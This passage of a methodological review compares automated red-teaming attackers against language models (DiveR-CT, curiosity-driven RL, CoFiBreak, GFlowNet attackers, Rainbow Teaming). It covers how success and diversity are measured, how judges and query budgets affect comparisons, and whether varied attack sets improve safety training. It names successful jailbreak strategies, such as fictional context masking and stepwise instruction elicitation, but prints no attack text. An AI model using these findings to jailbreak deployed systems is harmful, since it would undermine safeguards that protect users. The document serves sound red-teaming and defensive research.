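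They compared plain reinforcement learning, Hong and colleagues' curiosity-driven method and their own. They varied the weight of the success reward in the curiosity-driven method. In their own, they varied the level of success beyond which the attacker gets no further credit, which leaves it more room to pursue diversity. All four diversity scores cover only successful attacks and are averaged over three runs. The researchers inverted self-BLEU so that a higher score means a more varied set on every measure.

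| Method | ASR per attempt | Self-BLEU diversity | Vendi, n-grams | Mean embedding distance | Vendi, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity-driven | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.728 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity-driven | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.559 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.964 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
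| Curiosity-driven | 44.4% | 0.829 | 0.767 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.969 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

DiveR-CT leads at every level, though some of its leads are small compared with the variation between runs. In the first group, for example, the mean distances are 0.378 ± 0.012 and 0.360 ± 0.024. The success rates in the last group don't quite match, but this doesn't weaken the comparison, because DiveR-CT also has the higher success rate.

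The table also shows how much diversity each method loses as its success rate rises. When the curiosity-driven method's success rate rises from 44% to 87%, its self-BLEU diversity falls by almost a third, while its mean embedding distance stays the same. A paper that reported only embedding distance would not show this loss. Over a similar range of success rates, DiveR-CT loses 6% on mean distance and 25% on the Vendi score for n-grams.

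Matching depends on the target. Zhao and colleagues kept the curiosity-driven method's default weight against the more robust Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, and its success rate dropped sharply. DiveR-CT had higher success and diversity on these models. This is good evidence that the default weight doesn't carry over to harder targets, but weaker evidence about what the curiosity-driven method could do, because they didn't adjust its weight for these models.

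Whether success rates match also depends on the judge. Zhao and colleagues rescored the attacks with a hate-speech classifier that none of the attackers had trained on. Plain reinforcement learning's success rate fell sharply, and attackers with higher original success rates generally had larger drops. DiveR-CT kept a higher success rate than its competitors in all three groups, so the methods' success rates no longer matched. This change strengthens the argument for DiveR-CT, but a different judge could have weakened it.

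### Sweeping one setting

Running the same method at several settings gives a line on the chart instead of a point. Hong and colleagues did this for plain reinforcement learning by varying the sampling temperature and the penalty for diverging from the original language model. A heavier penalty increased diversity and reduced success. A higher temperature also increased diversity. None of these runs matched the curiosity-driven attacker on both diversity and success.

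This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two points, because it answers the objection that the new method is just the old one with a different setting. But it requires testing the old method across a range of settings, and researchers have more reason to do that for their own method.

Song and colleagues swept the weight of all the diversity rewards in CoFiBreak on 30 HarmBench intents, with five attacks per intent:

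| Diversity weight | ASR@5 | Intents broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.0% | 30 of 30 |
| 0.7 (standard setting) | 93.3% | 28 of 30 |
| 1.5 | 73.3% | 22 of 30 |

The first two rows differ by two intents. Even the drop to 22 is not very precise. If the intents are independent, the 95% intervals for 28 and 22 successes out of 30 are about 78% to 99% and 54% to 88%. Song and colleagues report that a clearer trade-off appears only beyond a weight of 1, and that diversity at 1.5 is still well above its level without a diversity reward. That comparison doesn't show whether the last increase in weight raised diversity. If it didn't, a weight of 1.5 is worse than 0.7 and is not on the frontier.

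The choice between ASR@1 and ASR@5 also matters. These four versions of CoFiBreak come from another experiment on the same 30 intents:

| Version | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | Within-intent distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.7% | 93.3% | 0.259 |
| Different judge of success in training | 72.7% | 93.3% | 0.249 |
| No removal of intent in the reward | 70.7% | 100.0% | 0.220 |
| Diversity reward for ineffective attacks too | 41.3% | 86.7% | 0.321 |

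The second version dominates the third on ASR@1. On ASR@5, the third version is on the frontier and the standard version dominates the second. The last version looks like a reasonable compromise on ASR@5, where it loses 7 points for a 24% gain in distance, but it loses 25 points on ASR@1. These frontiers are fragile, because the second version's lead over the third on ASR@1 is about three successful attempts out of 150.

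### Change during training

Researchers can also track an attacker's success and diversity during training. Tava trained attacker and target in alternation and measured the attacker after each of its 24 updates, always against the original, frozen target. A fall in success against the current target could have meant either a weaker attacker or a stronger target.

Tava's diversity measure compares an attacker with its own untrained version:

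Attack Diversity Retention = Σ d(u) / Σ d(0), each summed over intents

d(u) is the mean embedding distance between an intent's valid attacks after update u, and d(0) is the same distance before training. A ratio of 0.75 means that the attacks have lost a quarter of their original spread. Tava decided in advance to report reduced diversity only if the whole 95% interval was below 0.75 and the attacker was still effective, which required, among other things, a rise in ASR@1 of at least ten percentage points.

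Each round consisted of two attacker updates, and there were formal checks after rounds 4, 8 and 12. The untrained attackers had an ASR@1 of 4% or less. Each cell gives ASR@1 and then diversity retention:

| Check | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 4 | 42%, 1.08 | 4%, 0.84 | 35%, 0.79 |
| Round 8 | 92%, 0.67 | 38%, 0.77 | 58%, 0.79 |
| Round 12 | 85%, 0.63 | 58%, 0.61 | 77%, 0.63 |

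All three runs first met the criterion at round 12. Over all 24 checkpoints, the rank correlation between diversity and success was between −0.84 and −0.91. Diversity correlated just as strongly with the number of updates, so diversity and success may have changed over the same period without a direct trade-off between them.

The individual steps look less like a trade-off between diversity and success. By round 4, run 1 had become much more successful without losing diversity, while run 2 had lost diversity and gained almost no success. Run 3 became more successful between rounds 4 and 8 without losing diversity. Run 1 did worse on both measures at round 12, its final round, than at round 8. The fall from 92% to 85% is a difference of only two of the panel's 26 intents, but it shows why the last checkpoint isn't automatically the best one to report.

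Longer attacks explain some of the decline. Even before training, long attacks were closer together in embedding space than short ones, and in two runs the average attack roughly doubled in length. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, retention at round 12 was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72 instead of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The length-matched values still indicate a decline, but their intervals extended above 0.75.

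Repeated measurement also lets researchers choose when to stop. Tava ended training early, partly for budget reasons, after seeing all three intervals fall below 0.75 at update 22. The final checks came after that decision. Tava discloses this and treats the intervals as descriptive, because stopping at a favourable moment tends to make results look more certain than they are.

Retention is useful for tracking one attacker but not for comparing different ones, because an attacker that was repetitive from the start and stayed that way would score 1. Comparing attackers also requires the underlying distances, which fell from 0.22–0.24 to about 0.14 in Tava's runs.

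### What makes comparisons unfair

Measuring diversity over all attacks, rather than only the successful ones, favours weak attackers. Only about 96 of the 2,598 questions (3.7%) from Perez and colleagues' untrained attacker drew an offensive reply, so its diversity score mostly describes failures. The most diverse attacker in Beutel and colleagues' table succeeds 1% of the time. When Zhao and colleagues scored only successes, the untrained attacker, which had a success rate of 0.1%, had a mean distance of 0.018, lower than that of any trained attacker. The small number of successes may partly explain this low value, but the result shows that diversity rankings can depend heavily on which attacks are scored.

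A related problem arises when researchers run the same attacks against several targets. Song and colleagues treat diversity as a property of the attacker and use one value for all targets. So on GPT-5-mini, CoFiBreak's diversity score describes a set of attacks, most of which failed. They also separately count the strategies among successful attacks, which avoids this problem.

Scoring only the successful attacks makes the sets unequal in size, which affects self-BLEU, Vendi scores and counts of strategies. Drawing samples of equal size corrects for this, as does rarefaction for counts. Unequal numbers of queries are harder to correct for. Song and colleagues gave every attacker ten attacks per intent, but a Crescendo attack took 11 model calls on average and a GOAT attack took 20, while a CoFiBreak attack took one call to a local model. However, CoFiBreak had already been trained against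 the first target in about 35,000 conversations (416 intents, three passes, and 28 conversations per intent in each pass). Crescendo had no such training, and it developed its conversations against GPT-4.1 rather than the model on which the researchers scored them. Which attacker uses more queries overall depends on how many intents the developer wants to test.

Beutel and colleagues' results show how much measured success can depend on the judge. The Moderation API in effect checks whether a response is harmful. When the researchers checked instead whether the response fulfilled the specific goal, success fell from 96% to 0 for the attacker with only a success reward, from 89% to 15% for the one with goal-specific rewards alone, and from 86% and 79% to 3% for both attackers with diversity rewards. The attackers had mostly learned to get some harmful response and ignore the goal. The attacker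 with goal-specific rewards alone ranks second among the trained attackers by the Moderation API but first by the stricter judge.

An attacker that chooses its own intents can raise its success rate by picking easy requests and its diversity by changing the subject. An attacker given fixed intents can't do either unless the judge accepts attacks that have drifted from them. Results for the two kinds of attacker therefore aren't directly comparable. Song and colleagues left methods such as DiveR-CT and the curiosity-driven attacker out of their comparison because these methods don't write attacks for a given intent.

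An attacker also tends to do well on the score it was trained to raise. Zhao and colleagues trained a version of DiveR-CT with a reward for distance from all earlier attacks, a quantity close to the mean embedding distance they report. At the same success rate, this version had a higher mean distance than the standard one (0.411 versus 0.391) but did worse on the other three diversity measures. If the paper had reported only mean distance, this version would have seemed more diverse.

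A common test framework removes some of these differences. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts 37 attack methods into one framework with interchangeable datasets, judges and targets, and analyses diversity, efficiency and stealth as well as success. On one target, Grok 4.1 Fast, one method succeeded 1.5% of the time and another 90.5%. Shared components make such a gap easier to interpret, but the methods still differ in effort, because some send a single message and others run searches with several cooperating agents.

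### What a paper should report

For a reader to place a new attacker on a chart with others, a paper needs to give at least the following:

- The success rate with its definition (per attempt or ASR@k, and the value of k), the exact target, and the judge with its threshold. A second judge that played no part in training should score at least a sample.
- The list of intents, whether the attacker could choose or abandon them, and how often successful responses fulfilled the intent.
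- The diversity of the successful attacks, with the formula, the direction of the scale, the encoder or list of strategies, and the number of attacks in each set after reducing all sets to the same size.
- At least one diversity score that no attacker in the comparison was trained on.
- The number of queries to the target, separately for training and for each finished attack.
- The results of each training run, and the rule for choosing the checkpoint.

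If neither attacker beats the other on both diversity and success, researchers should also adjust the settings until the two attackers' success rates are about equal, as Zhao and colleagues did, and tune the older method as much as the new one.

Most of this fits into a table note. Researchers could also release one row per attack, without the attack text, listing its intent, strategy labels, length, near-duplicate family and each judge's verdict. Others could then recalculate the success rates, strategy counts and effective numbers under their own definitions, and add the attacker to charts that weren't in the original paper.

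## Whether diversity scores predict a useful attack set

A paper that reports everything on that list might still not show whether a higher diversity score makes an attack set more useful. A tester might want three things from a diverse attack set: attacks that people would also call different, training data that helps a target resist new attacks, and attacks that reveal weaknesses in other targets.

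### Human judgement

Testing a diversity score requires texts whose diversity is already known. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) produced such texts in two ways, both using the same three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and completing a three-word prompt.

In the first test, language models wrote sets of ten responses at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. Temperature controls how random the output is, so a good diversity score should rise with it. In the second test, crowdworkers wrote five responses to one prompt, making the content as different as possible. They then reworded one of those responses five times without changing its content. The wording varies in both sets, but the content varies only in the original five responses.

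These are the rank correlations between each score and the temperature or the kind of set, in the order stories / replies / prompts:

| Score | Temperature | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unique n-grams | 0.76 / 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.57 / 0.34 / 0.33 |
| Distance between n-gram counts | 0.71 / 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.56 / 0.33 / 0.36 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.65 / 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.59 / 0.68 |
| Human ratings of diversity | 0.69 / 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.63 / 0.78 |

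The two columns are on different scales. With only two kinds of set, even a score that separates them perfectly has a rank correlation of about 0.87 (if no scores are tied), so the human ratings for stories separate the two kinds nearly perfectly.

The n-gram scores followed temperature best, but embedding distance was much better at detecting differences in content. On the three-word prompts, the best possible cutoff for each measure sorted 68% of the sets correctly using the share of unique n-grams, 81% using embedding distance and 89% using human ratings, compared with 50% for guessing.

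Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the form of a text. So when Hong and colleagues measured more diversity at higher temperatures, part of the increase may have been only in wording. For the same reason, a score can rise reliably with temperature even if it measures little besides wording.

The second test didn't completely separate content from wording, since the share of unique n-grams still had a correlation of 0.57 on stories. So Tevet and Berant also released 3,000 examples chosen so that this share has no correlation with content. On the replies in this set, embedding distance had a correlation of 0.6 and human ratings had a correlation of 0.7.

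The results are only indirect evidence about attacks. Each set responds to a single prompt, which resembles comparing attacks on the same intent, but a difference in content is not necessarily a difference in strategy. Three rewordings of a question about baking bread would belong with the sets that have low content diversity. A plain question, a baker's story and a stepwise conversation are harder to classify because they all ask for the same information. The test also left out self-BLEU and the Vendi score.

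Researchers could run a similar test on attacks by giving people small sets written with a known number of strategies. Tevet and Berant found that raters did better when they judged a whole set than when they compared pairs, but struggled with more than ten texts. In a pilot, raters also gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor quality, so Tevet and Berant asked about quality separately in the main study.

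Samvelyan and colleagues checked judgments of attack success on 100 prompts and responses. They found 83% agreement between people, 81% between people and GPT-4, and 78% between people and Llama Guard. This supports their success rates, but it doesn't show whether people would consider the attacks different from each other.

### Safety training

If diversity makes an attack set more useful for safety training, a target trained to refuse varied attacks should also resist more attacks from other methods. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, tested this with the amount of data held fixed. (This is a different team from the Lee and colleagues who proposed averaging self-BLEU over subsets.)

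They generated 1,024 prompts with each of six attackers and had the target, Gemma-2b-it, write refusals to them. They then trained six copies of the target, one on each attacker's prompts, and tested every copy on prompts from all six attackers. In their own attacker, a GFlowNet first searches for effective prompts, and a fresh copy of the starting model then learns to imitate the best ones.

The table gives the success rates per attempt before any safety training. The last two columns show the results of replaying the prompts on ten other models.

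| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Average of ten other targets | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE (reward for success) | 98.5% | 9.1% | 0–90.8% |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85.2% | 49.7% | 22.9–77.2% |
| Prompting with examples | 18.3% | 16.7% | 7.7–27.3% |
| GFlowNet only | 11.6% | 13.6% | 4.5–43.6% |
| Imitation of public harmful prompts | 3.9% | 1.7% | 0.2–6.3% |
| Curiosity-driven, based on Hong and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 0% |

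The copy safety-trained on the two-stage attacker's prompts was the most robust to the other attackers that used reinforcement learning. None of the other five copies could withstand the two-stage attacker. Lee and colleagues give the success rates after training only in a chart.

The experiment used the same number of prompts from each method, but the number of successful attacks differed. Based on the table, the two-stage attacker's 1,024 prompts included about 870 successful attacks, compared with about 190 for prompting with examples and none for the curiosity-driven attacker. The two-stage set's advantage could therefore come from its success rate as well as its diversity.

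REINFORCE provides the most informative comparison. About 1,010 of its prompts worked, but nearly all were the same, and training the target on them protected it less than training it on 870 varied attacks. This is good evidence that extreme repetition makes a poor training set, but it doesn't show that a small increase in a diversity score helps.

The less useful attack set can even have the higher diversity score. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, Lee and colleagues report a mean embedding distance of 0.85 for the curiosity-driven attacker, which had no successes, and 0.68 for the two-stage attacker, which succeeded 63% of the time.

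The results also describe only these attack sets, not GFlowNets in general. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes GFlowNets as prone to unstable training and to collapsing onto a few patterns, and reports that the noisy rewards in red teaming make the collapse worse.

Lee and colleagues found that scores on six tests of general ability changed little after safety training. These tests don't directly measure whether the target model has started refusing harmless requests, and such refusals could also make it look more robust.

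Samvelyan and colleagues report that training on Rainbow Teaming's prompts made target models more resistant to unseen attacks and to further rounds of Rainbow Teaming, without reducing their general capabilities. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports that Rainbow Teaming also helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. The attack sets were evidently useful, but showing that their diversity made them so requires a comparison with a less diverse set of the same size.

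Rainbow Teaming could provide a nearly matched pair of attack sets. Its archives with and without the wording filter are the same size and have similar success rates, but very different self-BLEU scores. Training one copy of a target on each archive, then attacking both copies with other methods, would test whether the difference in self-BLEU affects the target's robustness.

### Overlap between training and test attacks

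A target can seem to resist new attacks when the test mostly contains near-duplicates of its training data. If s is the share of test attacks with a near-duplicate in the training set, then

Measured ASR = s × ASR on familiar attacks + (1 − s) × ASR on new attacks

Suppose every kind of attack succeeds 90% of the time before training. After training, familiar attacks succeed 1% of the time and new ones 60%. If 80% of the test attacks are familiar, the measured ASR is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 13%. The developer would report a fall from 90% to 13%, although new attacks still succeed 60% of the time.

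Splitting the attacks at random doesn't prevent this. If 1,000 attacks form 50 families of 20 near-duplicates, and the developer randomly picks 800 for training, practically every test attack will have a near-duplicate in the training set. Even if the families are only pairs, about 80% of the test attacks will. Each family needs to go entirely into either training or testing.

Overlap can also reverse a comparison between attackers. If developers train a target on half of an attacker's prompts and test it on the other half, the most repetitive attacker tends to produce the largest improvement. With REINFORCE's prompts, the ASR would probably fall from 98% to almost zero once the target learned to refuse what is essentially one prompt.

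Testing on other attackers, as Lee and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Five of their attackers started from a model trained on the same 3,003 harmful prompts, and the sixth took its examples from the same two collections. The GFlowNet-only attacker is also the first stage of the two-stage attacker, so their prompts may be especially similar. Two of the other tests have different limitations. The curiosity-driven attacker had no successes to prevent, and REINFORCE tests resistance to little more than one prompt.

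Some similarity between training and test attacks is acceptable, because a varied training set helps partly by coming close to more of the attacks that a target will face. But a paper should show how close they are, for example by reporting the ASR separately for test attacks at different distances from their nearest training attack. Embeddings mostly record the intent, so researchers should also hold out whole strategies from training. Dabas and colleagues designed their dictionary of skills to improve resistance to unseen attacks, and such a list could help define which strategies to hold out.

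### Other targets

Repetition makes transfer to other targets unreliable. In Lee and colleagues' replay, REINFORCE's prompts succeeded 91% of the time on Mistral-7B but never on the other nine models, including three related to the original target. The two-stage attacker's prompts succeeded at least 23% of the time on every model.

However, success on the original target, Gemma-2b-it, was enough to predict which attackers would transfer best, except for REINFORCE. The other five attackers rank in the same order on Gemma-2b-it as they do on average over the ten other models.

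Song and colleagues tested ten attackers on newer targets, and their results allow a rough check of whether diversity predicts success there. These are the rank correlations between an attacker's diversity score (across intents, with the intent erased) and its ASR@10:

| Target | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.36 | −0.02 |

With only ten attackers, a correlation has to be about 0.65 to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The highest correlation, 0.45, also depends on CoFiBreak, which ranks first on both diversity and success, and ADV-LLM, which ranks last on both. Without them, it falls to −0.07. The attackers differ in many other ways, so diversity might still help if everything else were equal. But a reader couldn't use these diversity scores to predict which attacker would do best on a new target.

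Wang and colleagues replayed attacks made for Gemma-2-9B on five larger models, including GPT-5-Chat, and found that QDRT's attacks transferred best. The ranking therefore carried over to other targets. But they measured transfer with coverage and the QD-Score on the same grid of harms and styles, so the result doesn't link coverage to a benefit outside the grid.

Different targets may have different weaknesses, which is a stronger reason to want varied strategies. When Song and colleagues labelled CoFiBreak's successful HarmBench attacks with their 397-entry list, the most common strategy on GPT-5-mini was "fictional context masking". On Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro it was "stepwise instruction elicitation", although "explicit illicit objective" was more prominent on Gemini than on Claude. The ten most common strategies made up only 47% to 55% of uses on each target, so an attacker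 limited to those ten would miss much of the variety.

These results all come from one attacker, CoFiBreak, and one labelling method. A strategy that CoFiBreak uses often can be the most common among its successful attacks even with a modest success rate. But the three targets received the same attacks, so CoFiBreak's mix of strategies can't by itself explain the differences between targets. Success rates for each strategy would separate the targets' weaknesses from the effect of how often CoFiBreak uses each one.

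The mix of intents could explain some of the differences, because CoFiBreak broke far more intents on Gemini than on GPT-5-mini. The entry "Explicit illicit objective" seems to describe the request more than the technique, so its prominence on Gemini may partly reflect which requests succeeded there. Comparing the targets only on intents that all three answered would help check this.

Labelling errors could also make the remaining 45% to 53% of uses look more varied than they are. Relabelling the attacks with a second model, as Wang and colleagues did for QDRT, would show whether the differences between targets persist, and running another attacker would show whether they extend beyond CoFiBreak.

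Mean embedding distance has the most evidence of the diversity measures in these studies, but it only partly matches human judgement and only weakly predicts success on other targets. Cell coverage and strategy counts have some support from training or replayed attacks, but whether people would sort the attacks the same way still needs testing. These studies only assume that self-BLEU, nearest-neighbour distance and the Vendi score are linked to a more useful attack set.
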